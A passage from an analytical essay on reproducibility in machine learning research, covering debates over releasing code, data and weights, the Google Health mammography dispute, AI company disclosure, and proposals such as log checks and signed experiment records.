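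That depends on how people react to failure. A student who could not get word2vec to work from the paper might well have assumed she had made a mistake, and the authors could have told her so. Releasing the code may have delayed the discovery of the mismatch in this case, but the person who documented it needed the code to find it.

Their other example, Adam, supports them less well, because withholding its code would not have explained how its default settings were chosen. Adam is a standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, and many people have reimplemented it because it is simple. But neither the paper nor the code explains the choice of default settings, and researchers in different areas began changing them, which caused confusion.

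Raff and Farris admit that they are not sure how to design a good experiment to test their idea. Their nearest evidence is that in Raff's earlier reimplementation of 255 papers, 36 percent could not be reproduced from their content, although many came with code. This suggests that code does not guarantee a good description, but not that it causes a bad one. Advocates can also cite *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) as a reason to share more. It describes how, when researchers shared only some of their code and data, people who tried to reproduce the work kept running into undocumented steps and undisclosed human decisions.

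Raff and Farris call open source code valuable and do not want to ban it. They object to conferences treating it as a sign that the science is sound. Conferences could avoid much of the problem by requiring a full description as well as the code, but someone would still have to check that the two match.

### Scores and claims

All these critics want better tests of technical results. Tianqi Kou argues that even a sound technical result leaves the claims that affect other people mostly unexamined.

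*From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) starts from the responsibility gap, the difficulty of finding anyone who can fairly answer for harm done by an autonomous machine. Matthias wrote in 2004 that the gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). Goetze adds in *Mind the Gap* that designers are far removed from the eventual outcomes and that each member of a large team plays only a small part in them. The problem is worse for researchers who publish a general method, because other people turn it into a product and decide where to use it.

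*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not create such a gap. Kou probably doesn't need the philosophical claim that it does, since he mainly needs the practical point that researchers seldom answer for harm that follows from their work.

Kou proposes to narrow the gap by shifting the focus of replication from a model's performance to a paper's claims. He defines model performance replicability as getting the same performance in a replication study, and claim replicability as being able to make the same research claim after one. A paper usually contains several claims, and some may replicate while others do not. Kou accepts that claim replicability resembles Gundersen's idea of reproducing an interpretation. The main difference is that Kou includes what he calls social claims, which concern the good a method will do in the world.

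One paper Kou cites describes a program that judges risk from text messages sent by pregnant women. The paper makes a performance claim, that the program significantly outperforms the best earlier methods, and a social claim, that it will make the staff who use it more efficient and reduce costs. Kou relies on a review of 100 papers from leading conferences. Those papers concentrated on justifying performance and seldom defended social claims, and only two mentioned possible negative effects. Yet he thinks outsiders are more likely to adopt a method because of its social claims, since they can understand those without technical training.

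Kou illustrates the difference with a hypothetical misinformation detector. Its developers claim that it outperforms existing models with 95 percent accuracy, and that it is the first to reduce human moderators' workload significantly, because moderators can see the reasons for its verdicts. A replication study gets only 85 percent, which at least casts doubt on the performance claim. But the moderators' workload still falls, though by less than in the original study because they spend more time making up for the detector's mistakes. No other detector explains its verdicts in this way, so the claim to be first also stands. Kou concludes that judging the study by its accuracy score alone would unfairly deny its value.

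The conclusion depends on the workload, but he gives no figures for it. Suppose moderators need 1,000 minutes to check 1,000 posts without help. With the detector's explanations, they need 500 minutes, plus some time to correct each mistake. The table shows the total time.

| Time to correct each mistake | 95% accuracy (50 mistakes) | 85% accuracy (150 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 600 minutes | 800 minutes |
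| 4 minutes | 700 minutes | 1,100 minutes |

If a mistake takes up two minutes of a moderator's time, the social claim still holds at the lower score, but at four minutes the moderators would be better off without the detector. Kou is right that the score does not settle the matter, but it does affect the answer, and a checker also has to measure how moderators work.

Kou's detector example is mainly about protecting authors from an unfair verdict, while his other example has more to do with holding them accountable. He imagines a model for decisions such as university admissions, whose authors claim that it predicts equally well for different racial groups and that using it will make decisions fairer. A rerun confirms the equal accuracy, but Kou says the fairness claim fails to replicate, because critics have argued that technical fixes of this kind are limited and may even backfire. He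 is probably right that equal accuracy does not establish fairness. But nobody in his example has used the model and found that decisions became less fair, so "unproven" would describe the claim better than "not replicated".

Data leakage also complicates Kou's account. He treats the performance claim in the admissions example as replicated once the rerun gives the same result. But the program in the hospital example gave the same score every time, and its performance claim was still false for new patients.

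### Why authors should answer for their claims

Kou borrows part of his moral argument from Goetze. Parents take responsibility when their child misbehaves at a party, even though the child acted independently. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility, and he thinks people can also have it for their own past actions. A truck driver who kills a child without breaking any rule will still ask what he could have done differently. Kou thinks researchers are in a similar position if they made unsupported social claims when nobody was checking them. He thinks their obligation to make amends is strong because being a scientist is central to who they are and examining their own methods is part of the job.

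He also argues, more practically, that authors make their claims just as they make their models. Many developers, buyers and users may contribute to harm from an AI system, but researchers usually choose the words of their papers themselves. They can blame a disappointing score on randomness or a change in the data. They can less easily excuse an unsupported promise to help moderators, since they could have left it out, qualified it or said which readers it was meant for.

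The practical argument is the better of the two. The truck driver may feel obliged to examine his conduct, but accountability as Bovens defines it requires someone else who can demand an explanation. Kou quotes this definition and concedes that the repercussions are currently clear only between authors and reviewers. His proposal would make it easier to see who should answer for a claim, but not who should demand the explanation.

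Kou also argues that authors deserve blame only in some cases, depending on whether they broke an accepted norm and why. Unsupported social claims are common practice, and it is hard to prove that anyone meant to deceive. An author may therefore be "accountable but not deserving of blame".

### Objections to Kou's proposal

Dang and Bright argue that scientists may properly publish conclusions that are false, unjustified or not believed by their authors, because such conclusions can lead to later discoveries. Kou replies that Dang and Bright had in mind claims addressed to other experts. He thinks social claims are closer to scientific testimony to the public, because many people without training in machine learning now read about its methods and apply them. The distinction is reasonable, but the same sentence in a paper may reach both audiences. Kou admits that nobody knows enough about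 who reads these claims to sort them reliably by audience.

Another objection is that social values should not influence scientific judgment. Kou replies with the philosopher Heather Douglas's view that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand but may not count as evidence themselves. For example, before claiming that a program for predicting reoffending does good, researchers might have to study both its accuracy and how judges respond to its scores. This answers the charge that values would distort the findings, but it leaves open who decides how much evidence is enough.

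*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) answers further objections. Some people object that machine learning researchers have no training in social questions. Kou and colleagues reply that there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing. Others fear for free inquiry, and the paper cites AIDS activists in the 1980s, who challenged how scientists designed drug trials and helped bring about a second valid approach, closer to ordinary medical practice. Still others suggest deleting social claims from papers. Kou and colleagues think this would not work, because funders, reviewers and the public would still assume the research was useful.

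Their answer about deletion creates a problem for Kou's earlier argument. He recommended that authors leave out claims they cannot support, and held them responsible partly because they control the wording. If readers will infer a social claim whatever the authors write, the authors control much less. It seems fairer to hold them responsible for what they wrote, and perhaps for obvious misreadings they could have prevented with a sentence.

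Kou and colleagues also concede that they have not traced how a claim in a paper leads to harm. They mention Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, and papers that praised such technology as nearly as good as people. But they do not show that anyone involved in the arrest relied on those papers. Politicians had at least quoted Reinhart and Rogoff's figure. Kou and colleagues reply that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The uncertainty does justify more research, but it makes it hard to say what consequences a particular author should face.

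Advocates of reproducibility can accept much of this. Kou sees nothing wrong with wanting scores to replicate, as long as researchers do not stop there. He also wants authors to list all their claims in one section, with the evidence for each, which is another form of documentation. A reviewer could then ask why the researchers who built the misinformation detector expect it to save moderators time. Someone would still have to give it to moderators and measure their hours to find out whether it does.

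## The case for withholding some material and verifying results in other ways

Drummond, Raff and Farris, and Kou don't object to researchers sharing research files, but hospitals and companies often do. These organizations' best argument is that a few competent people can check a result, while a file posted online reaches everyone, including competitors and people who mean harm, and nobody can take it back. If those few people could check the result in confidence, or from less material, full release might do more harm than good.

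Medical AI researchers often withhold data or code. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, found that 74 percent of recent papers on AI for healthcare rely on private datasets or do not share their code. Of the 371 studies covered in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026), only 65 offered any code, even on request. *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation* (2026), a review of AI for dental images, attributes restricted access to patient privacy, hospitals' data rules, proprietary software and commercial systems. These reasons apply to different artifacts, so a good reason to withhold data may not justify withholding code.

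### Reasons for withholding data, code and weights

The case is strongest for data. Removing patients' names from medical scans reduces the risk to their privacy but does not eliminate it. Researchers may also have permission to use someone else's data but not to share it. A hospital can reasonably trust one team to protect its scans and still refuse to put them online.

Training code normally contains no patient records, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold it. Companies more often worry about security or about helping competitors. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), a paper on checking results without full release, rejects authors' excuses that they had no time to tidy their code or that the programmer has left. In response to the worry about competitors, it argues that secrecy gains a company only a little time if its paper describes the method well enough for others to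 reimplement, and that a paper without such a description has little scientific value.

A few months' lead can be worth a lot to a company, and readers can learn from a paper that something is possible before they can do it themselves. If a company had to either release everything or publish nothing, it might well publish nothing.

Releasing a model's weights can compromise privacy. A model often behaves differently on examples it was trained on, so someone with the weights and a woman's scan might be able to work out that she was in the study. The weights may also be the company's product, since anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. If the model is capable enough to help with a cyberattack, anyone with the weights can use it for that purpose.

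According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, people usually accept a compromise in which a company releases the weights and the code for running the model, perhaps under a binding license, but not the training code. This suits a company that wants to protect its training methods but doesn't help one that fears misuse, because the released material is what people could misuse.

### The Google Health dispute

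*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), published in Nature, reported that a Google system could surpass human experts at predicting breast cancer from mammograms (breast X-rays). The system reduced false positives, or false alarms about healthy women, by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 points on British data. The researchers did not release their training code, which they said depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They said their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with public software.

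Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. The Google system combined three networks, called the lesion, breast and case models. Haibe-Kains and colleagues looked in the paper for the settings that anyone would need to train them:

| Setting | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each training step) | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
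| How the learning rate changes | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimizer (procedure for adjusting weights) | Stated | Stated | Missing |
| Momentum (a setting some optimizers need) | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Batch size (examples per step) | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

Half of the 16 applicable settings were missing. The paper also lacked the settings for augmentation, in which researchers randomly change training images to add variety. VentureBeat reported that augmentation might have produced several versions of the same patient's images and biased the results. That would be a serious error if some versions had ended up in the test data, but outsiders could not check whether they had.

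Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted Google to release the code even if nobody else could run it, perhaps with a small public or artificial dataset to show how it worked. They thought Google could share the weights too, using differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much a model reveals about any one person. They accepted that some data might have to stay private, but in that case they wanted the researchers to publish the system's predictions alongside the correct answers, or at least let a few highly trained independent investigators see the data and verify the analysis. Without such materials, they wrote, the paper was "a promotion of a closed technology". They pointed out that geneticists have shared sensitive data and complicated programs for decades, under clear and enforced guidelines.

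McKinney and colleagues replied in the same October 2020 issue of Nature and gave separate reasons for each artifact. Their largest source of data was OPTIMAM, a British database that Google had helped fund. Any researcher could apply to use it, and another group had already published results from it. The American scans belonged to a hospital system. Its ethics board had approved sharing them with a trusted partner once identifying details were removed, but wide release would have changed the balance of risks and benefits for patients.

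They argued that most of the important code was already public, because they had built on open-source programs that Google had released. The rest mainly moved data and coordinated Google's computers, and they considered it of "scant scientific value" to others. They refused to release the model because regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and people might misuse it without oversight. They added that liability for errors was unsettled, that the weights might expose private training data, and that medical technology had to remain "a sustainable venture".

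They also thanked their critics for pointing out the missing settings, and supplied those settings in an addendum with more detail about augmentation. This was a modest success for accountability, because critics could demand an explanation in a journal and the authors had to answer and correct the record, though it took more than eight months from the day Nature received the complaint.

The reply is convincing about the American scans but less so about the code. If the unreleased code was as mundane as the researchers said, competitors would have learned little from it. Data leakage also often begins in code that moves data around. The case against releasing the model combines concern for patients' safety with concern for Google's income. A research-only license might have eased the safety concern but not the commercial one.

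When the exchange ended, the remaining code, the model and the American data were still closed. The reply did not address the suggestions about publishing predictions or admitting independent investigators. Outsiders could apply for the British data and train a similar system, but they could not check the larger reduction in false alarms that Google had reported on the American data. Nature faced much the same complaint in 2024, when it published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, without the program's code.

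Other researchers have tried bringing models to the data. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes a collection of shared models, with software that installs them, runs them on a dataset the user chooses and scores the results. A hospital can test the models on its own scans without sharing the scans. This protects patients' privacy and provides a better test than using the main public collections of mammograms, which are small and outdated. But developers have to hand over a trained model, which Google had declined to do.

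### What leading AI companies disclose

OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4, the large language model it released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains exam scores and safety tests but no details of the model's size, hardware, the amount of computing used in training, the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become more important as models became capable of more harm.

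OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This fits the idea that a few people can check what the public cannot see. But OpenAI did not name these third parties, and advisers chosen by a company may be poorly placed to impose consequences on it.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-4 had seen any of the exam questions in training, and for each exam it reported the lower of two scores, one including the questions it had seen and one excluding them. It also found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had got into the training data by mistake, and left that benchmark out of its reported results. These were sensible precautions against leakage, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the check because the company kept the training data secret.

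Such secrecy is now common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of this drop, but some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

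IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Training data and training compute were among the subjects the 13 companies disclosed least about. Companies usually publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests, so readers often cannot tell whether a high score comes from ability or from training on the questions.

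DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their main models but averaged only 30 points. Fear of misuse can hardly be the main reason for their secrecy, because they gave away the part that people could misuse. They may be protecting their methods from competitors or avoiding lawsuits. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

### Checking logs and result files

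Hicsonmez and colleagues expect many authors to go on withholding code, and by their count the share of conference papers that come with code has recently fallen. They also doubt that reviewers would read it. Of 74 submissions they oversaw at recent computer vision conferences, 16 included code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those papers mentioned the code, both just to praise the effort. They therefore propose two quicker checks that reviewers could make before a conference accepts a paper. These checks would fall short of reproducibility, which they define as a successful rerun with the original code and data.

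In the first method, authors submit the logs that their software already records during an experiment. For each main result, the logs should give the size of the dataset and the model, the amount of computing and how heavily the processors were used. Training logs should also show the settings and how the model's errors changed over time, and test logs should show the final scores. The reviewer checks the logs against the paper. For example, if the authors say they trained on 10,000 pictures for ten epochs, with 100 pictures in each step, training should take 1,000 steps. If the log shows 1,500, they trained for longer or on more data than they reported.

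The second check concerns the reported scores:

1. The authors submit a file of the model's outputs on the test data, the correct answers and the short program that calculates the score. Ideally they put these in an online notebook so that the reviewer has nothing to install.
2. The reviewer reads the program and makes sure that the correct answers are genuine and that the authors have not left out difficult cases.
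3. She runs the program and compares the score with the one in the paper.
4. She rates the two as similar enough, questionably different or definitely different.

The conference would take the ratings from both checks into account when deciding whether to accept the paper, and would publish them.

Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers on two examples of the second check. A short script took about 5 minutes on average, and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. They conclude that most papers would need less than an hour in total, which seems plausible for papers that use standard measures of success. But the trial measured reviewing time, and five reviewers and two scripts are too few to establish how often busy reviewers would notice a mistake.

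The invented hospital program from the discussion of data leakage shows which errors the second check would find. The program was right about 68 of 100 patients, including 20 it had memorized. If the authors had mistakenly reported 86 percent, a reviewer would find the error in minutes. She would not find the leak, because the file does contain 68 correct answers. Someone who later discovered the duplicate patients could remove them from the file and count 48 correct answers out of 80 without running the program.

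A dishonest author could defeat both checks by copying correct diagnoses into the file of predictions until 90 of them matched, then writing logs to match. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that AI makes this easy. They argue that the checks would still catch careless authors, and that a cheat who was caught could no longer claim to have been careless. The second point matters for accountability because journals and employers find it hard to punish an error that might be innocent.

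Hicsonmez and colleagues think logs raise almost no privacy, licensing or security problems. That may be true for a university team, but a company might disagree, because the logs would include the model's size, the amount of computing and the training settings, details that OpenAI refused to disclose about GPT-4. Reviewers have to keep submissions confidential, but under the proposal the conference would publish the material once it accepted the paper. The conference could instead publish only the ratings, but other readers would then have to trust the reviewers.

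Authors could also ask for an exemption, and private data would be an acceptable reason, although reviewers might think less of the paper. The Google Health paper might have qualified. The second check is close to Haibe-Kains and colleagues' suggestion to publish predictions and correct answers, so exempting private data would remove the check in a case where critics most wanted it.

A more ambitious idea would protect both the company and the reader. Authors would upload their code, data and model to a secure server run by an independent body, where competitors could not see them. The server would run everything and issue a report, and a language model would check the code for tricks such as hard-coded answers. Hicsonmez and colleagues like this idea but think the server would be too expensive and complicated to run in the near future.

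### Results that authors cannot disown

Another proposal addresses forged logs. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want every reported number to come with a record of the computation that produced it, in a form that the author cannot later alter or deny. They borrow the term "nonrepudiation" from computer security, where it means that someone cannot deny having sent or received a message.

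Their own tool, K-Veritas, produces such a record as follows:

1. The author starts the experiment through an observer program, which requires a short addition to the usual command.
2. The observer records what the experiment prints, including the scores, and measures the activity of the processors and memory every second. It also takes a digital fingerprint of each code file. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file.
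3. When the experiment ends, the observer combines everything into one fingerprint of 64 characters and sends only that to an outside service.
4. The service signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the author never holds.
5. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the record has not changed since.

If an author later changes a score of 79 to 81 in the record, the fingerprint no longer matches and the signature fails. If she changes it only in the paper, a reviewer can see that the paper and the record disagree. According to Keita and Homan, the chance that a record passes the check but differs from what the observer saw is at most ε_sig + ε_hash. Here ε_sig is the chance of forging the signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding another record with the same fingerprint, and both are practically zero.

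But the guarantee covers only what the observer recorded. The outside service receives only a fingerprint, so it cannot check whether the record is true. The observer runs on the author's own machine, and Keita and Homan concede that someone who tampers with the operating system or the hardware can feed it false information. They hope to prevent this with security features built into processors.

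An author can produce a misleading record without going that far. In the invented comparison of methods A and B, A won only with seed 1. K-Veritas logs every run that the observer sees, including failures, so a team that tried all five seeds under observation would leave a record of five runs. The team could instead try the seeds in private, choose seed 1 and repeat only that run under observation. The repeat should give the same scores, so the record would be genuine but show only one run. Keita and Homan admit that unobserved runs remain a gap, which preregistration would narrow but not close.

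A researcher could also cheat by training a real model that scores 84 percent and having the program print 91. The hardware measurements would then match the work the paper describes. Keita and Homan reply that someone who runs a demanding fake does most of the work of real research. That seems overstated, since training a mediocre model is usually much easier than inventing a better one. The best defense is to read the code, which K-Veritas packages with the record. Hardware measurements are also no help for very short experiments. In one public record, of a test that lasted 1.8 seconds, the tool reports too little information for a judgment.

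A signed record would also fail to catch data leakage. The hospital program did score 68 percent, and the record would confirm that score despite the leakage. Keita and Homan accept that verifying an experiment's numbers does not fix a bad design.

Competitors would learn less from this system than from full release. The data never leave the author's machine, and authors can withhold chosen code files while keeping the files' fingerprints in the record. If a journal or an employer later demands an original file, the fingerprint will expose any substitute. Until then, nobody else can check the file for a line that prints a false score.

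For companies that want to reveal even less, Keita and Homan suggest a minimal version of the record with only the final scores, times, software versions and random seeds. This would hide the type of hardware and other internal details, but reviewers would also lose the hardware measurements they need to spot a crude fake.

Keita and Homan want conferences to make signed records optional at first, then expected, and eventually compulsory for all papers with experiments. They think this would take three to eight years. The public registry held only 43 records in the autumn of 2026. A service that signs everyone's results would also have a lot of power over what counts as science, and anyone who stole its key could certify anything. Keita and Homan take this objection seriously and want an independent nonprofit to maintain the standard, with several organizations eventually sharing the job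 of signing. They would also let conferences accept a paper without a record or reject a paper with one.

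## Whether shared code and data let others confirm a result

Logs and signed records are substitutes for releasing everything, so their value depends partly on how well full release works. Several groups have tested this by trying to reproduce published AI papers. In most cases, they succeeded more often when they had the original code as well as the data. The size of the difference is uncertain because the best-known comparison covers only 22 papers. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the shared files and how much from the kind of authors who share them.

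### Reimplementing papers without the authors' code

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes his attempts to reimplement 255 papers between 2012 and 2017, mostly for a software library he was writing. He avoided the authors' code and left out any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. If a paper claimed a 700-fold speedup, he accepted a 300-fold one. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 percent.

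Raff then compared the successes and failures on 26 features. Readability had the strongest link with success. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete program, and he reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once. This measure is a limited guide to readability, because someone whose program isn't working will go back to the paper. Papers that stated their hyperparameters or had more tables also did better, while papers with more equations per page did worse. He had access to a computing cluster but never reproduced a paper that needed one. The year of publication made no difference, even though the oldest paper dated from 1984. Raff says this could mean either that there is no reproducibility crisis or that there has been one for decades.

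Help from authors seems to have mattered a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. This gap is very large, although authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. It is misleading to say, as other researchers sometimes do, that authors' help raised the success rate from 63.5 to about 85 percent, because Raff probably wrote mostly when he was stuck. He reproduced 46 percent of the 50 papers he asked about and 68 percent of the other 205.

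The unanswered emails also show how weak accountability can be after publication. Raff asked these authors to explain their work, but he deliberately does not name the papers he failed to reproduce, so authors who did not reply faced no consequences from his study.

The 93 papers he failed to reproduce were not necessarily wrong. He rarely suspected false results and mostly blamed unclear notation, missing steps or missing settings. One of his successes took four and a half years of intermittent work. He made all the attempts himself, and someone with a different background might have struggled with different papers.

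### Reproducing papers with the authors' code

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to reproduce 30 studies, the ten most cited empirical AI articles from each of the years 2012, 2014 and 2016. The researchers dropped eight because they could not obtain the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They used the original code where they could find it and otherwise wrote their own. They did not contact the original authors.

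| What the authors shared | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The definitions of success are generous. A full success means that every experiment the team finished agreed with the paper, even if the team finished only a few. One full success rests on a single experiment out of ten. A partial success requires only one experiment to agree. In one partial success, the team finished eight of 68 experiments, and seven of the eight disagreed with the paper.

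The two percentages also come from different tests, because the team mostly reran the code when it had it and reimplemented the method when it did not. A rerun is easier to pass. The invented hospital program would have counted as a success despite its data leakage. Gundersen and colleagues accept that a result may not be a true finding unless someone checks and understands the code.

Lack of time also explains part of the gap. Of the five data-only studies that gave no result, three could not be finished in the time available and two had descriptions too vague to follow. Of the ten that gave a result, half agreed with the paper at least in part. Having the code saves work, but an unfinished attempt is not evidence against a paper.

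Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that code quality hardly seemed to matter. Poorly documented or incomplete code was not associated with failure, but in all five studies where the online dataset differed from the one in the paper, the team failed to reproduce the findings or got no result. The finding about data is plausible, but the one about code partly reflects the sample, because the team could discover most faults in code only when authors had shared it, and it reproduced nearly all of those papers.

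Others have had much less success with shared code. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which researchers could repeat only 25 to 32 percent of the selected papers by running the code. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI in computer security, published between 2013 and 2022. Of these, 298 came with artifacts. The team got 46 percent of those artifacts to run, and only 20 percent of the code repositories it tested gave the published results.

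*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, had better results. It randomly sampled 50 papers with code from the 2026 spotlight papers at the machine learning conference ICML. It dropped 14, six of them because the code or other artifacts turned out to be unavailable. Five people using coding agents then separately tried to reproduce 1,463 results from the remaining 36 papers.

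| Outcome | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Published score matched the reruns | 70.3% |
| Experiment ran but gave a different score | 12.5% |
| Missing files, software conflicts or faulty code | 12.7% |
| Too much computing needed, or restricted access | 4.4% |

Wang and colleagues counted a published score as a match if it fell within a range around the average of the five reruns. The range was wider when the reruns varied more. If the reruns gave 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, for example, the range would run from about 75.2 to 84.8, so a published score of 84 would match even though no rerun scored above 82. This is a reasonable way to allow for chance, but it is lenient with unstable results. In about a third of the matches, the gap between the highest and lowest rerun was more than 10 percent of the published score.

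The success rates of 20, 70 and 86 percent therefore measure different things. Olszewski and colleagues looked for the published results in a whole subfield, Wang and colleagues tested individual results from papers that reviewers had rated highly, and Gundersen and colleagues gave credit for partial success on famous papers. An ordinary paper with code probably does worse than 86 percent.

Shared code can fail to reproduce the published score for several reasons. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that some authors release code without the tricks that raised their score, such as combining the predictions of several models. Other code has bugs. Wang and colleagues found a program that silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. One model's error measure was 8.898 with the released code and 2.288 after a repair, close to the paper's 2.303. Anyone who ran only the released code might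 have concluded that the paper was wrong.

A paper can pass a conference's artifact review even if the shared code did not produce the numbers in the paper. Keita and Homan point out that the usual badges certify only that the code is complete and runs.

### An estimate for the whole field

A much broader estimate is based on the study of 22 papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which Gundersen also co-wrote, examined all 56,800 main-conference papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024.

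They gave the text of each paper to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and asked whether the paper was empirical and whether it documented seven things: open code, open datasets, how the authors split the data, pseudocode (an outline of the program), hardware, software versions and the experiment's setup. They had refined the questions on 400 papers that people had already labeled. To check the model, they labeled another 160 papers by hand, and its labels for open code matched theirs on 93 percent. Most of its errors were papers it wrongly credited with open code. The published error rates imply that it found open code in 81 of the 160 papers, while people found it in 74.

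Among the empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29 to 4 percent. A few classification errors could not have produced changes this large. But a paper counted as having open code if it mentioned a link, which the model could not open, and partial code counted the same as complete code. The six papers that Wang and colleagues had to drop suggest that these limitations matter.

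The increase may not have continued after 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues reported that code sharing fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, three of which Coakley and colleagues also cover. However, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for the artifacts of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of those three conferences. The model could fully check 687 of the papers and found code and data for 77 percent of those.

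To estimate how many papers others could reproduce, Coakley and colleagues applied the success rates from the 22-paper study to their own counts. In 2024, 64 percent of papers had code and data, and another 27 percent had open data only:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

The estimate is therefore 64 percent, which coincidentally equals the share of papers with code and data. The other 9 percent of papers used private data, and their reproducibility is unknown. The calculation in effect counts none of them as reproducible. The same method gives 28 percent for 2014.

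The success rates are much less certain than the counts because they come from samples of 7 and 15 papers. Using a standard 95 percent interval, 6 successes in 7 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 49 to 97 percent, and 5 in 15 with a rate of about 15 to 58 percent. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the estimate for 2024.

| Papers in 2024 | Share | Rate used | Low end | High end |
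|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and open data | 64% | 86% | 49% | 97% |
| Open data only | 27% | 33% | 15% | 58% |
| Estimate for all papers | | 64% | 35% | 78% |

The range of 35 to 78 percent is somewhat too wide, because the two rates are unlikely to both be at the same end of their intervals. But the range leaves out other sources of error. If only full successes count, the rates become 5 of 7 and 1 of 15, and the estimate drops to about 48 percent. The intervals also apply only if the most cited papers of 2012 to 2016 are like ordinary papers of 2024.

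Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain and say they inferred it from documentation, without testing any papers. The same caveat applies to the estimated rise from 28 to 64 percent. Because they used the same two rates for every year, the rise comes entirely from the increase in sharing and is not separate evidence that results have become more reliable.

### Whether sharing causes the difference

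Careful researchers may be more likely both to share their code and to get their results right. If so, others would reproduce their papers more often even if the code itself made no difference.

Suppose that others can reproduce 90 percent of careful authors' papers and 30 percent of careless authors' papers, whether or not the code is shared. Suppose also that 80 percent of the authors who share code are careful, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. Others would then reproduce 78 percent of the papers with code and 42 percent of the papers without. A conference that required everyone to share code because of this gap would not increase the percentage of its papers that others can reproduce.

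This possibility also affects the estimate for 2024. Only 13 percent of papers had open code in 2014. If the researchers who shared code then were unusually careful, the much larger group who share it now are probably less careful on average, and a success rate based on papers from 2012 to 2016 would be too high for today's group.

Raff's study offers some evidence against a large effect of this kind. He did not use the authors' code, so if sharers were much more careful than other authors, he should have found their papers easier to reimplement. He found no significant relationship between released code and success. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as his about one time in five. But if sharers also put fewer details in their papers, as Raff and Farris fear, that could have hidden the effect of their greater care. Raff also excluded papers whose code he had already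 seen, which may have affected the comparison.

Salunkhe and colleagues gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, grouped by what the authors had released. The best agent in each group reproduced 41 percent of the papers with code, data and weights, 27 percent of those without weights and 15 percent of those without code. These rates are low partly because the study left out the strongest commercial models to save money. The pattern matches that of the older 22-paper study, but the comparison has the same weakness, because each group contains different papers by different authors. The agents also had to do more work when they had less material.

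A better method is to keep the paper the same and change only what outsiders receive. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication*, using four papers whose results other people had already reproduced. They deleted parts of the original code and asked AI agents to fill the gaps from the paper's description and run the experiment. The best success rate was 36.5 percent with one function missing and 9.6 percent with two. With five missing, most agents almost never succeeded. Newer agents would surely do better, but missing code made these sound results harder to confirm. The decline cannot be due to careless authors or false results, because the papers were the same throughout.

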